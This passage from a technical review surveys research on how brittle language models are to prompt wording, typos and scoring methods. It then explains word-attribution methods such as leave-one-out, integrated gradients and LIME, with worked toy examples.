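All of these models had at most a few hundred million weights and did one task each. In *Learning the Wrong Lessons*, Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025) looked for shortcuts in general-purpose models with billions of weights. They studied a prompt's grammatical pattern, meaning its sequence of parts of speech. "Where is Paris located?" has the pattern adverb, verb, name, verb. If that pattern appears mostly in geography questions during training, a model may come to treat it as a sign that the answer is a place. The researchers report that a trained model answered "France" even to "Quickly sit Paris clouded?", which has a similar pattern but no meaning.

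For a controlled test, they further trained OLMo-2, a family of open models with 1, 7 and 13 billion weights, on 21,606 facts from Wikipedia. The facts fell into 17 kinds, such as the country a place is in, the genre of a work or a person's occupation. Each kind had its own sentence pattern, which was deliberately vague. For example, a prompt about a place ended "is generally understood to have a fundamental association with", and the model had to supply the country.

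The researchers then varied the prompts in five ways. They also gave each fact the sentence pattern of a different subject, for example asking about a country with the pattern for genres. The table uses the Paris question to illustrate the five types and gives the share of correct answers from the 13-billion-weight OLMo-2-Instruct, a version tuned to follow instructions:

| Prompt type | Illustration | Subject's own pattern | Another subject's pattern |
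|---|---|---|---|
| Exact wording from training | Where is Paris located? | 0.94 | 0.40 |
| Synonyms | Whereabouts is Paris situated? | 0.93 | 0.42 |
| Antonyms | Where is Paris undefined? | 0.93 | 0.56 |
| Disfluent (random words) | Quickly sit Paris clouded? | 0.13 | 0.24 |
| Paraphrase with a new pattern | Can you tell me where to find Paris? | 0.84 | 0.50 |

Replacing words with their opposites made almost no difference as long as the pattern stayed the same, but changing the pattern to that of another subject cut the largest model's accuracy from 0.94 to 0.40. Accuracy fell by similar amounts in the smaller models, from 0.93 to 0.42 and from 0.92 to 0.51, so greater size did not stop models from relying on the shortcut. Size did help with paraphrases, where accuracy within the subject rose from 0.53 in the smallest model to 0.84 in the largest.

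The disfluent prompts are an exception, and they suggest that the "France" example is less typical than it sounds. In this experiment, the largest model gave the correct answer only 13% of the time when the prompt was random words in the right pattern, although other researchers have found models to be overconfident on nonsense inputs.

The experiment also gave the models a strong reason to use the pattern, because the prompts were so vague that it was often the best clue to what kind of answer was wanted. When the researchers put "Catalonia" into the sentence pattern for "what kind of thing is this?", a model completed the sentence with "province". They expected "Spain" and counted this as wrong, but "province" is a sensible reply if sentence patterns indicate the type of answer. The results therefore show that large models can tie grammar to subject matter very tightly, but not how often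 ordinary training data lead them to do so.

Shaib and colleagues tested finished models on tasks from FlanV2, a public collection of training tasks that each come with a fixed set of prompt templates. One task was to label tweets as positive, negative or neutral. With synonyms in the prompt, accuracy was lower on other templates than on those familiar to the model. It fell from 0.85 to 0.48 for the 7-billion-weight OLMo-2, from 1.00 to 0.44 for GPT-4o-mini, and from 0.69 to 0.36 for GPT-4o.

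Other results fit less well. GPT-4o-mini lost only 0.06 with antonyms on the same task, and it did better on unfamiliar templates when the words were random. Meta's Llama-4-Maverick hardly changed on an entailment task (0.84 and 0.81 with synonyms), which the researchers take as a sign that it had memorised the material. On the tweets, it scored 0.33 with synonyms under both kinds of template but fell from 0.67 to 0.22 with antonyms.

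The method also exaggerates the drops in performance. The researchers did not know which templates a model had seen in training, so they counted a template as familiar if the model answered correctly with it and as unfamiliar if it did not. Any model whose answers vary with wording, for whatever reason, would do worse on the templates counted as unfamiliar. The researchers call their findings on GPT-4o and Llama-4 speculative because they could not confirm that either model had been trained on FlanV2. They did not test reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before answering and now include most leading systems.

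*Semantic Content Determines Algorithmic Performance* (Ríos-García, Alampara and Jablonka, 2026) tested four models on counting the items in a list. Each list had clear separators, no duplicates and only one kind of item, such as cities, chemicals, phone numbers or emojis. The difference in accuracy between a model's best and worst kinds of item was 41 percentage points for OpenAI's reasoning model o3, 24 for Claude Sonnet 4, 14 for DeepSeek-V3 and 6 for Kimi-K2.

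Marking every item with tags left o3's gap at 41 points, so the model could probably already tell where one item ended and the next began. Letting o3 reason for longer tended to widen the gap. Ríos-García and colleagues did not trace the gap to a particular shortcut, and they found that further training on unrelated data changed which kinds of item a model counted badly. All four models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may count better. People would not think to look for this failure, since anyone who can count twenty cities can count twenty chemicals.

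### What people infer from a few successes

That last inference is reasonable when it concerns a person, as *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) explains. There are countless ways to misunderstand an idea, but people fall into only a few of them, and consistently. Someone who thinks that a haiku has lines of five, eight and five syllables will get every haiku wrong in the same way. A short exam can therefore rule out all the usual misunderstandings.

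The paper defines this formally. An interpretation of a concept is a function f that marks each possible example as valid or invalid, and f* is the correct one. A set of questions S is a keystone if every interpretation a *person* might hold that agrees with f* on all of S is f* itself. A person who passes the keystone therefore understands the concept. For a language model, this is guaranteed only if its possible misunderstandings are the same as people's, and shortcuts violate that condition. A person who sees that "The judge was paid by the actor" entails "The actor paid the judge" almost certainly understands the passive, whereas BERT could get the same answer by matching words.

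The researchers used definitions as the initial test of understanding and evaluated seven models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology. The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2% of the time. Even after giving a correct definition, they misjudged about 28% of proposed examples, compared with the 50% error rate expected from guessing, and failed on 40% of requests to write or edit an example. For instance, GPT-4o correctly explained an ABAB rhyme scheme, then wrote lines that did not rhyme and acknowledged that they didn't.

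Mancoridis and colleagues call this potemkin understanding, after the fake villages. Their claim that no person would answer this way is weaker than their other claims, because they support it with selected examples and did not give the same tasks to people. Some students can recite a definition but fail to apply it. The researchers tried a stricter keystone that also required several correct judgements of examples, but it made the models' later answers only modestly more reliable.

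In *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) used a survey to test whether people do generalise from models in this way. Participants estimated how likely a language model was to answer a question correctly. They then saw how it had answered a different question and could revise their estimate. The survey collected 18,972 such judgements on questions from 79 tasks, ranging from law to tracking the positions of football players.

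For most random pairs of questions, seeing the answer to one did not change people's estimate for the other. When it did, the change was fairly predictable from the text of the two questions. People were more likely to revise their estimate after a wrong answer than after a right one. For instance, an error on an easy question tended to lower their expectations for a hard one.

People's expectations of language models were often wrong in particular cases. Llama-2-70B correctly calculated the marginal propensity to consume, an economic quantity. This led people to expect more of it on basic arithmetic, but it failed there. It also kept track of three players who swapped positions in a match, then failed on an almost identical problem.

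People choose what to use a model for, so misjudging its abilities can make a more capable model perform worse in practice. Vafa and colleagues imagine one model that can do only arithmetic, and another that can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus but not the simpler single-variable kind. The second is at least as good on every question. If users notice that the first model is limited and give it only arithmetic, it makes no errors. If they assume that the second can do all mathematics and give it equal amounts of the three kinds, a third of its answers are wrong.

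To look for this effect in real models, the researchers scored how well people's expectations matched eight of them. For each question, y is 1 if the model answers correctly and 0 if not, and b is the probability that a person would expect it to. The score averages

yb + α(1 − y)(1 − b)

and rescales the result to lie between 0 and 1. The first term rewards confidence in right answers, and the second rewards doubt about wrong ones. A larger α makes wrong answers count for more. Setting α to 1 fits someone who will use a model when they are more than 50% sure of it, and setting α to 99 fits someone who needs to be 99% sure.

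GPT-4 had the best score of the eight at the 50% level, 0.569, and the worst at the 99% level, 0.379. On this measure, people were too confident in the most capable model where mistakes had serious consequences. The reversal is slight, though, since the best score at the 99% level was 0.392. The researchers took b from a BERT model trained on survey answers about an unnamed language model, so they did not measure people's beliefs about GPT-4 in particular.

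Other experiments suggest that experience does not quickly correct these expectations. *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023) reports that people expected an AI system's abilities to be correlated even after seeing evidence that they were not. *Human Learning about AI* (2024) describes laboratory experiments with math problems whose difficulty for people was unrelated to ChatGPT's success on them. Participants still relied heavily on human difficulty to predict ChatGPT's performance, and their mistaken beliefs persisted after they had seen many results. They were less inclined to overuse the system when the experimenters made it seem less human.

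## How brittle current models are

Most of the failures described so far come from models released in 2025 or earlier. If newer models no longer change their answers when somebody rewords a question or mistypes a word, then brittleness is no longer a reason to explain their predictions, and only opacity remains. Researchers still disagree about whether newer models are brittle in this way, partly because they change different things about the input and partly because they score the answers differently.

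### Changing the prompt but not the question

In *Brittlebench*, Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) ran an unusually broad test, which they revised in October 2026. They applied fifteen perturbations (deliberate changes to an input that show how the output responds) to six sets of multiple-choice questions, including MMLU, which covers a wide range of academic subjects, and GPQA, which contains graduate-level science questions.

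A perturbation counted as harmless to the meaning if the right answer stayed the same and the question kept all the information needed to find it. GPT-5 judged 2,400 questions altered by the four riskiest word-level changes and rejected only five, including one where a split had broken up "greater than". Three experts checked a smaller sample, and their labels matched GPT-5's 94% of the time. A question can pass this test and still be tiresome to read. The typo program gives every word a 50% chance of an error, a far higher rate than most users would produce.

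The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy five of the eight models lost, averaged over the six question sets. For each group, it includes only the most damaging change.

| Change to the prompt | Claude Opus 4.5 | GPT-5 | Qwen3-32B | Llama-3.3-70B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word-level (typos, missing small words, split or merged words, extra spaces) | 6.5 | 9.3 | 7.5 | 7.5 | 9.4 |
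| Padding (five quotation marks, spaces or line breaks at each end) | 1.9 | 0.8 | 5.4 | 6.7 | 21.6 |
| Additions (a persona, an emotional appeal, an explanatory paraphrase) | 1.6 | 4.8 | 0.8 | 1.9 | 14.8 |
| Paraphrase written by GPT-4o | 0.4 | 5.7 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.0 |

Word-level changes lowered every model's score, and the commercial models did no better than the large open ones. Typos lowered Claude Opus 4.5's score by 4.3 points, and random runs of extra spaces lowered it by 6.5. Paraphrases barely lowered most models' scores.

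GPT-5 is the exception. The researchers ran the August 2025 version in its minimal thinking mode, in which it reasons little before answering. Oddly, ten of the fifteen changes lowered its score by similar amounts, between 3.5 and 5.7 points, even though they included changes as different as adding a persona and adding spaces around punctuation. The cause may therefore be something the runs had in common, such as how often the model put its answer in the required format. If so, the typos themselves would account for perhaps half of the 9.3-point drop.

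A single perturbation changed the ranking of the six open-weight models in 63% of cases. This figure counts any change, even a swap between two adjacent models, which leaves a rank correlation of 0.94 with the original order. Spaces around punctuation had little effect on the ranking, with an average correlation of 0.91. Line breaks at the ends of the prompt changed it substantially, lowering the average correlation to 0.63.

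Romanou and colleagues also tried two tests in which the model writes out a solution. On programming problems, word-level changes cut Qwen3-32B's score from 37% to 1% because the model copied split words from the prompt into its code, producing lines like "return numbe r - i nt(numbe r)". These errors stopped the programs from running, though their logic was often correct. On school mathematics, additions to the prompt raised Llama-3.3-70B's score from 54% to 66%.

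### How much of the variation comes from the prompt

A drop in average accuracy does not show how often individual answers change. Brittlebench therefore splits the variance of a model's results into two parts. Let Y be 1 when an answer is right and 0 when it is wrong. Then

variance of Y = variance of the questions' average scores + average variance within each question

The first term is large when some questions are always easy for the model and others are always hard. The second is large when the model answers the same question correctly under one prompt and incorrectly under another. Brittleness is the second term's share of the total.

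Suppose a model answers two questions under four wordings each:

| | Wording 1 | Wording 2 | Wording 3 | Wording 4 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question A | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Question B | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |

Suppose a model answers two questions, each under four different prompts. It gets Question A right every time and Question B right twice, so its accuracy is 6/8 = 0.75 and the total variance is 0.75 × 0.25 = 0.1875. The average scores on the two questions, 1 and 0.5, each lie 0.25 from 0.75, so differences between questions account for 0.25² = 0.0625 of the variance. Across prompts, the variance is 0 for Question A and 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 for Question B, so differences between prompts account for the mean of the two, 0.125. Brittleness is the share of the total variance that comes from the prompts, which is 0.125 / 0.1875, or two thirds.

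The prompt part made up roughly half of the variance in most of the open-weight models and more than a quarter in the two commercial models. A model can have a high share and still rarely go wrong. If it gets 99 questions right under all four wordings and a hundredth right under only two, its accuracy is 99.5%, but the prompt part's share of the variance is still about 50%. The share also depends on which perturbations the researchers choose, since harsher ones increase it.

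Romanou and colleagues ran each prompt only once. Some models answer the same prompt differently on different runs, so they could not separate this variation from the effect of the wording. They therefore treat the part they attribute to the prompt as an upper bound on the wording's effect.

### Right answers marked wrong

Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Flaw or Artifact?* that much of the reported sensitivity to prompts comes from the way answers are scored. Evaluations often score multiple-choice questions by comparing the probabilities the model assigns to the possible answers, without letting it write a reply. For open questions, software often searches the reply for an answer in a fixed form. A correct answer in another form then scores zero, and a new prompt template can easily change the form the model uses.

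They tested seven models, the newest from April 2025, with twelve templates per task. On ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions, Gemma-2-9B's accuracy ranged from 25% to 90% across the templates, with a standard deviation of 0.28. When another language model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, judged whether the replies matched the right answer, the standard deviation fell to 0.005. The average rank correlation between templates for the four open models rose from 0.30 to 0.92. The judge was not essential, since a program that recognised equivalent expressions gave about equally steady results on a set of mathematics problems.

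Some of the Brittlebench results seem to reflect the same problem. Its software lets a model reason freely, then reads the letter between two answer tags. This is less rigid than comparing probabilities, but it still fails if the tags are missing. Llama-3.1-8B scored 22% with quotation marks around the prompt, and 11% when the prompt also included worked examples. Guessing among four options would give 25%, so a model that scores far below that is probably giving answers the software cannot read. Of the prompt changes, quotation marks and line breaks also altered the rankings most.

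Unreadable answers may also account for some of Claude Opus 4.5's measured loss of accuracy. In a separate analysis of its reasoning, Romanou and colleagues left out questions where they could not extract an answer. Typos, missing small words and extra spaces then lowered its accuracy by 2.8 points on average, compared with 4.3, 4.6 and 6.5 in the main test. Unreadable answers may not explain the whole gap, because the two analyses may weight the question sets differently. Asking the model to reason step by step reduced the loss only a little further, to 2.4 points.

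A judge is also a language model, so its verdicts could depend on its own prompt. Hua and colleagues got nearly the same results with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. *Auditing and Repairing LLM-as-Judge Failures in a Production Text-to-SQL Pipeline* (2026) tested Claude Opus 4.7 as a judge of database queries with five different prompts. Its agreement with human markers ranged from 0.64 to 0.79, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. The paper calls this stable because the error margins overlap, but with only 234 items, the margins are wide enough that the test could miss a real difference.

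### Steady averages and unsteady answers

Hua and colleagues also had people mark the replies to 50 questions from each of six datasets, with each question asked using all twelve templates. For 73% of the questions, all twelve replies got the same mark. The figure was 86% on ARC-Challenge and 52% on GPQA. They present this as further evidence that templates hardly matter.

The same result also means that more than a quarter of the questions went from right to wrong, or back, at least once. Rigid scoring cannot explain these changes, because people marked the answers. Random sampling cannot either, because the researchers had the models output the most likely token at every step. But twelve identical marks in a row is a strict standard. If each template independently had a 2.6% chance of changing the mark, that would be enough to produce the 73%. The changes probably cluster on harder questions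 instead, as the GPQA figure suggests.

Averages can hide such changes because they cancel out. On a test of a hundred questions, if a new wording makes ten right answers wrong and ten wrong answers right, accuracy stays the same although twenty answers have changed. Sadrieh (2026) measured how often this happens in four models in a master's thesis, *Prompt-agnostic Language Models*. The interaction between the wording and the question accounted for 54% of the variability of individual results, and a single template was rarely the best or the worst for every question.

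Steady averages are reassuring for someone choosing between models, but they don't help an end user who asks a single question, because errors that cancel out over a hundred questions can still make that one answer wrong. Under the 2019 argument, this end user is also the person who would get an explanation.

### Rewording

The two main studies agree on the average effect of paraphrasing. In Brittlebench, every model except GPT-5 lost at most 1.2 points on paraphrased questions when the prompt contained no worked examples. Romanou and colleagues add that a language model's paraphrase may make a question easier by tidying its wording.

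Other recent work has mostly found the same. *When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026) tested whether four models attend first to a living being or to an object. Gemini 3.8 Flash rewrote the prompts, and the 262 rewrites that two other models both accepted as equivalent produced no reliable shift in the decisions. In *aiXamine* (2026), GPT-5 scored high on all versions of a test that included rewrites in the style of Shakespeare, the Bible and tweets, although its scores ranged from 83% to 95%, which is not a trivial spread.

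Kostić, Fallon and colleagues (2026) seem to contradict this in *Same Meaning, Different Scores*. They had a language model replace words in MMLU questions with synonyms, and 23 models lost an average of 7.7 points. GPT-5-mini lost 9.3 and Gemini 2.5 Flash lost 8.8. Changing the sentence structure instead lowered scores by only 1.6 points on average.

The paper's own example, however, raises a doubt about whether the synonyms keep the original meaning. A question about the psychologist Abraham Maslow has the answer "Hierarchy of needs", the name of a theory, which the altered version calls "Ladder of necessities". A student who knew the theory might hesitate too. The ranking of the models on MMLU barely changed, as one would expect if the altered questions were simply harder for all of them. The larger models lost more points, but some of the smallest were already guessing, so their scores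 had little room to fall.

*Hallucination-R1* (2026) tested adversarial rather than ordinary paraphrases, training a model to reword questions so that they keep their meaning but lead other models into error. On questions that GPT-5 had first answered correctly, a single rewording produced a wrong answer in 4.5% to 9.9% of cases, depending on the question set and the version of the paraphrasing model. When several rewordings of each question were tried, at least one produced a wrong answer in 12% to 26% of cases. Some of these answers might have changed even if the original question had been repeated unchanged, since the test included only questions that GPT-5 answered correctly the first time.

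### Typing mistakes

Hua and colleagues varied the instructions and the answer format but not the questions, so their results do not show how models handle typing mistakes. A better marking scheme can give credit for a right answer in an unexpected form, but it cannot help if the model misread the question.

*Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested a newer model than Brittlebench did, with milder noise. In one word out of ten, it replaced a letter with its neighbour on the keyboard, so that "explains" became "expkains". Averaged over four tests, GPT-5.4's accuracy fell from 90.8% to 81.5%. With its thinking mode on, accuracy fell further, from 90.5% to 75.8%. These figures are rough, because each test used only 100 questions. Filler such as "um" and "you know" did almost no harm in the open models that the paper tested more fully.

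They attribute the damage to the way misspelt words are split into tokens. A familiar word is often a single token, while a misspelt one breaks into unusual pieces, and the attention blocks then give those pieces disproportionate weight. Inserting filler into the prompts of Llama-3.1-8B added as many tokens as the typos did but lowered accuracy less, so the extra length alone does not explain the drop. The splitting does not fully explain it either, because swapping two letters in the same experiment broke up words just as much but barely lowered accuracy.

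Losses were largest on school mathematics, where most of the failures involved numbers. A wrong digit in a price can't be corrected the way "expkains" can, because nothing else in the question shows what the digit should be. If the noise changed digits, part of the loss is not due to brittleness. Romanou and colleagues avoided this problem by keeping typos out of equations and mathematical expressions.

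### Models from the middle of 2026

Few published tests cover models as recent as GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.7 Flash. *The Marathon of Scientific Reasoning* (Lyu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) tested these three and five others on 620 science problems turned into tasks of 3 to 13 steps, in which later steps build on earlier ones. It disturbed the tasks in thirteen ways. Models that were more accurate on the undisturbed tasks did not reliably cope better with the disturbances, and some declined more. Once an error had spread beyond the step where it arose, it usually persisted as the model continued.

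Only some of this is brittleness as defined here. Replacing a scientific term with an equivalent or expressing a quantity in another unit should not change a model's conclusion. But several of the disturbances remove a necessary condition, introduce a false premise or alter the data, and a model that reaches a different conclusion from altered data may be reasoning correctly. Those tests measure whether a model notices bad information, which is useful to know about a scientific assistant but separate from brittleness.

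### What makes a model less sensitive

Qin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions*, looked for causes in 50 open models. They broke each output score into the effects of combinations of words. For the idiom "green hand", meaning a beginner, the joint effect of the two words is

I = v(green, hand) − v(green) − v(hand) + v(neither)

where v is the model's score for the right answer when only the words in brackets are visible. The researchers then made trivial changes to the prompt template, such as writing "ANSWERS" for "Answers", and compared the effects.

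Sensitivity was lower in models that were larger, trained to follow instructions, or designed to use all their weights for every token, and when the prompt included worked examples. But even when the answer stayed the same across templates, most of the stronger effects of word combinations reversed direction, more than doubled or fell by more than half, so an explanation based on those combinations would change with the template. Because the measure is of relative change, shifts in the weaker effects seem as important as shifts in the strongest.

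Two of the four factors, model size and worked examples, did not have consistent effects in other studies. Kostić and colleagues found that larger models were steadier on two tests but less steady on MMLU. In Brittlebench, putting quotation marks around the prompt lowered Qwen3-8B's score by 16.5 points without worked examples and 27.3 points with them.

*Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity* (Liu and Chu, 2026) offers a partial explanation for prompt sensitivity, based on models of up to 4 billion weights. In Llama-3.2-3B, two prompts with the same meaning begin with similar activations, which then move apart from layer to layer. Forcing the activations to match at one layer reduced sensitivity. Sadrieh found that different phrasings of the same instruction often push a weight in opposite directions during training. Resolving these conflicts nearly halved the variance of individual results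 in fully retrained models, with little loss of accuracy.

### Medical questions

*Semantic repeatability and reproducibility of GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash* (2026) is one of the few studies to separate the effect of wording from random variation. It used 15 questions about H5N1 bird flu, with five rewordings of each and 30 runs of every prompt. Average similarity between answers was between 0.93 and 0.97 on a scale from 0 to 1. On 13 of the 15 questions, GPT-5's answers to different wordings were more alike than its repeated answers to one wording, so rewording added no visible instability. The score doesn't measure correctness, and two nearly identical answers could still differ in one important number.

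Kostić and colleagues included a clinical test with written answers, marked out of 50 against medical guidelines. Substituting synonyms lowered scores by an average of 1.25 points, and changing sentence structure lowered them by an average of 0.54. Both effects were much milder than that of synonyms on MMLU.

Alkaeed (2026), in *When Large Language Models Fail in Healthcare*, reports more alarming results. In one example, reordering the description of a 72-year-old smoker changed the diagnosis from chronic obstructive pulmonary disease to fluid in the lungs. But the models include GPT-3.5, Llama 3 and ClinicalBERT, which are several generations old, so the results are poor evidence about a system a hospital might buy now.

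### What would settle the dispute

The bird flu study is well designed in one respect, because it repeats every prompt. In the earlier example, the model answered Question B correctly under two of four wordings. Suppose a researcher runs each wording ten times. If two wordings always succeed and the other two always fail, the wording determines whether the answer is correct. If every wording succeeds about five times, the model's answers vary by chance and the wording is irrelevant. A single run of each wording can look the same in both cases. Repeated runs let researchers split the variance into parts for the question, the wording and chance, using a formula that Romanou and colleagues give in an appendix.

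A better test of brittleness would have to accept a right answer in any form, with people checking a sample of the marking. It should include typing errors about as often as users make them, and people should answer the same garbled questions to show how much of the difficulty lies in the text. It should test current models in the modes that customers use, and customers often don't use GPT-5's minimal thinking mode. The results should include the share of questions whose answers depend on the wording, since averages hide it.

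Such a test takes a lot of compute. Brittlebench took more than 1,800 evaluation runs with each prompt tried once, so trying each ten times would take more than 18,000.

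## The case for explaining individual predictions

Even an ideal test of brittleness would only count failures. It might show a developer that a model gets one in ten garbled questions wrong, but not what the model relied on in those cases or which other inputs it will get wrong. Supporters of explaining individual predictions think explanations can provide this information. If an explanation shows that a label depends on one word, the developer can predict errors on other texts where that word is misleading, then check whether they occur.

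In *Why Should I Trust You?*, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) trained a classifier to tell whether messages from online discussion groups were about Christianity or atheism, and it labelled 94% of held-out messages correctly. An explanation of one prediction gave heavy weight to "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which come from the message headers. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those were in the atheism class. The held-out messages came from the same collection, so the shortcut raised the test score too. Removing the headers didn't solve the problem, because the classifier then relied on the names of people who posted often.

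In the earlier studies of entailment and reading comprehension, researchers suspected a shortcut and built a test for it. Here nobody had to suspect "Posting" in advance, but someone did have to recognise that the word has nothing to do with religion. Ribeiro and colleagues' argument depends on this, because people know things about a subject that the data does not contain, and an explanation lets them apply that knowledge. In a medical dataset they also discuss, patients' ID numbers predicted the right answer. This is very hard to notice in the raw data, but obvious once the ID number appears at the top of a list of reasons.

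### From word scores to new failures

The case for explaining predictions is stronger if explanations can lead researchers to failures that nobody has seen yet. Mudrakarta, Taly and colleagues tested this in *Did the Model Understand the Question?* (2018), using a model that answered questions about pictures with 61.1% accuracy. They used integrated gradients, a method explained below, to score how much each word of a question contributed to the answer. Most high scores went to words such as "what", "how" and "there", while nouns often scored close to zero. For one picture, the model correctly answered "very" to the question "how symmetrical are the white bricks on either side of the building?" It gave the same answer when the researchers asked how spherical the bricks were, or how fast the bricks were speaking.

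If the scores were right, changing the subject of a question should make little difference. The researchers replaced subjects with unrelated nouns such as "childhood" and "tweet", and 75.6% of the questions that the model had answered correctly kept the same answer. Adding an empty phrase made of high-scoring words, on the other hand, should do a lot of damage. They compared three such phrases with three made of words that the scores marked as unimportant:

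| Phrase added to every question | Words in the phrase | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| in not a lot of words | High-scoring | 35.5% |
| in not many words | High-scoring | 32.5% |
| what is the answer to | High-scoring | 31.7% |
| tell me | Low-scoring | 51.3% |
| answer this | Low-scoring | 55.7% |
| answer this for me | Low-scoring | 49.8% |

Accuracy fell to 19% when a question counted as wrong if any of the three high-scoring phrases made the model fail, and to 46.9% under the same rule with the three low-scoring phrases. The comparison matters more than the 19%, since almost any added phrase lowers accuracy somewhat. The researchers wrote only six phrases, by hand, so the exact size of the gap means little, but every high-scoring phrase lowered accuracy much more than any low-scoring one.

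They also deleted every word except "color" from all the questions, and the model kept more than half of its original accuracy. This result is weaker than it sounds, because the model kept 44.3% of that accuracy with no question at all. It could often guess the answer from the picture.

Mudrakarta and colleagues used the same approach to improve Jia and Liang's attack on reading-comprehension models, which adds a misleading sentence to a paragraph. The attack was 50% more likely to succeed when the added sentence included the question's highest-scoring nouns.

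### Removing one word at a time

The simplest way to score words is leave-one-out. The software deletes a word, runs the model again and records how much the output changes:

importance of a word = score of the whole text − score of the text without the word

A toy sentiment model shows how this works. Let g be 1 if a text contains "good" and 0 if it does not, let n be the same for "not", and let the model's score be

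s = g − 2ng

"Good" on its own scores 1, while "not" on its own and an empty text both score 0. "Not good" scores 1 − 2 = −1. Removing "good" from "not good" leaves "not", so the importance of "good" is −1 − 0 = −1. Removing "not" leaves "good", so the importance of "not" is −1 − 1 = −2.

Li, Monroe and Jurafsky (2016), in *Understanding Neural Networks through Representation Erasure*, used leave-one-out to analyse a sentiment model's errors. They measured the relative change in the loss on the correct label, so a negative score meant the model did better without the word. The most harmful word was "revelatory", in the review "flat, but with a revelatory performance by michelle williams". Deleting it removed about 90% of the loss. Similar cases included "i should be enjoying this" and "the smartest bonehead comedy of the summer". These cases let them describe types of error, such as praise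 inside a concession, irony, and emotional words that belong to the plot, whereas a test score would only have shown how many reviews the model got wrong.

Researchers still use leave-one-out on current models. *Jevidence* (2026) removes one part of a document at a time and recalculates the probabilities of the possible decisions. This takes m + 1 runs for a document of m parts, so the paper trains a method that uses less computation to estimate these results from the model's attention.

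### Gradients and integrated gradients

The input gradient measures how fast the output changes as a word's embedding changes slightly. In the toy model, g and n can stand in for the embeddings if we let them take values between 0 and 1. The gradient is then 1 − 2n for "good" and −2g for "not". At "not good", where both variables are 1, the gradients are −1 and −2.

The numbers match those from leave-one-out because the toy score changes at a constant rate in each variable while the other stays fixed, so a tiny step and a complete removal give the same rate. In real networks the rate varies, so the two methods usually disagree. The 2019 toolkit also reports only the size of each word's gradient, not whether the word raised or lowered the score.

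Gradients can miss an important word. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives the example f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), which rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1 and then stays flat. At x = 2 the gradient is 0, although x alone accounts for the rise. A sentiment model that gives a review a near-maximum positive score could likewise have small gradients even for the words that produced the score.

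Their solution, integrated gradients, looks at the whole path from an uninformative input to the real one. A developer chooses a baseline x′, which for text is usually a sequence of embeddings filled with zeros. The software then moves in a straight line from the baseline to the real input x, calculates the gradient at many points along the way and averages it. For input number i of a model F,

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

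where α is the fraction of the path covered so far. A word's score is the sum over the numbers in its embedding.

In the toy model, the path from an empty text to "not good" raises g and n together, so both equal α. The gradient for "good" is 1 − 2α, which falls steadily from 1 to −1 and averages 0. The gradient for "not" is −2α, which falls from 0 to −2 and averages −1.

| Method | "good" | "not" | Sum |
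|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | −1 | −2 | −3 |
| Input gradient | −1 | −2 | −3 |
| Integrated gradients from an empty text | 0 | −1 | −1 |

The phrase scores −1 and an empty text scores 0, so the change to explain is −1, and only the attributions from integrated gradients add up to it. The methods differ because of the term −2ng, which is nonzero only when both words are present. Removing either word removes the whole term, so leave-one-out assigns the full −2 to each word. Integrated gradients split it, assigning −1 to each. "Good" also contributes +1 on its own, so its total under integrated gradients is 0.

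The sum always works out, apart from small errors in the numerical averaging. At each point on the path, the gradients give the rate at which each word is changing the score. Adding these changes up from start to finish must give the total change, just as adding up a car's speed over time gives the distance it has covered. Sundararajan and colleagues call this property completeness:

sum of all IGᵢ = F(x) − F(x′)

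They recommend using it as a check. Between 20 and 300 gradient calculations usually bring the sum within 5% of the right value, though a translation system needed 100 to 1,000.

Completeness does not make the result easier to interpret. A score of 0 for "good" suggests that the word is irrelevant, yet deleting it would change the phrase's score from −1 to 0. The result also depends on the baseline. With "good" as the baseline instead of an empty text, integrated gradients give "not" −2 and "good" 0, which is a sensible answer to the question of why "not good" scored lower than "good". A reader cannot tell from any of these pairs of numbers that "not" reversed the meaning of "good". Sundararajan and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not address interactions between inputs.

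Other complete methods can give different answers too. Shapley values, which come from game theory, add the inputs in every possible order and average the change each one makes. Suppose a model outputs the smaller of two numbers, and the first rises from 0 to 1 while the second rises from 0 to 3. Integrated gradients attribute the whole output of 1 to the first number, since it is always the smaller, while Shapley values attribute half to each. Sundararajan and colleagues, who proposed integrated gradients, consider it somewhat subjective which answer is better.

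Sarpong and Commey (2026) survey such methods in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* and conclude that none is free of assumptions. They cite a comparison of six methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. In their view, asking which explanation is correct usually makes no sense without stating the assumptions, such as what it means for a word to be absent. That answer is reasonable for a researcher, but a user who sees one set of coloured words cannot tell which assumptions produced it.

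### LIME

LIME, short for Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations, is the method behind the "Posting" example. It fits a simple model that imitates the complicated one for texts close to the one in question:

1. The software makes many versions of the text by deleting random words. It records each version as a list z′ of ones and zeros, showing which words remain.
2. It runs the original model on each version z and notes the output f(z), usually the probability of a label.
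3. It gives each version a weight, π(z) = exp(−D²/σ²), where D is the version's distance from the original text and σ sets how quickly the weight falls with distance.
4. It picks a limited number of words and fits a weighted sum of them, g(z′), that makes the total of π(z)(f(z) − g(z′))² as small as possible.

The weights in that sum are the explanation. The number of words is limited because few people could make sense of hundreds of weights.

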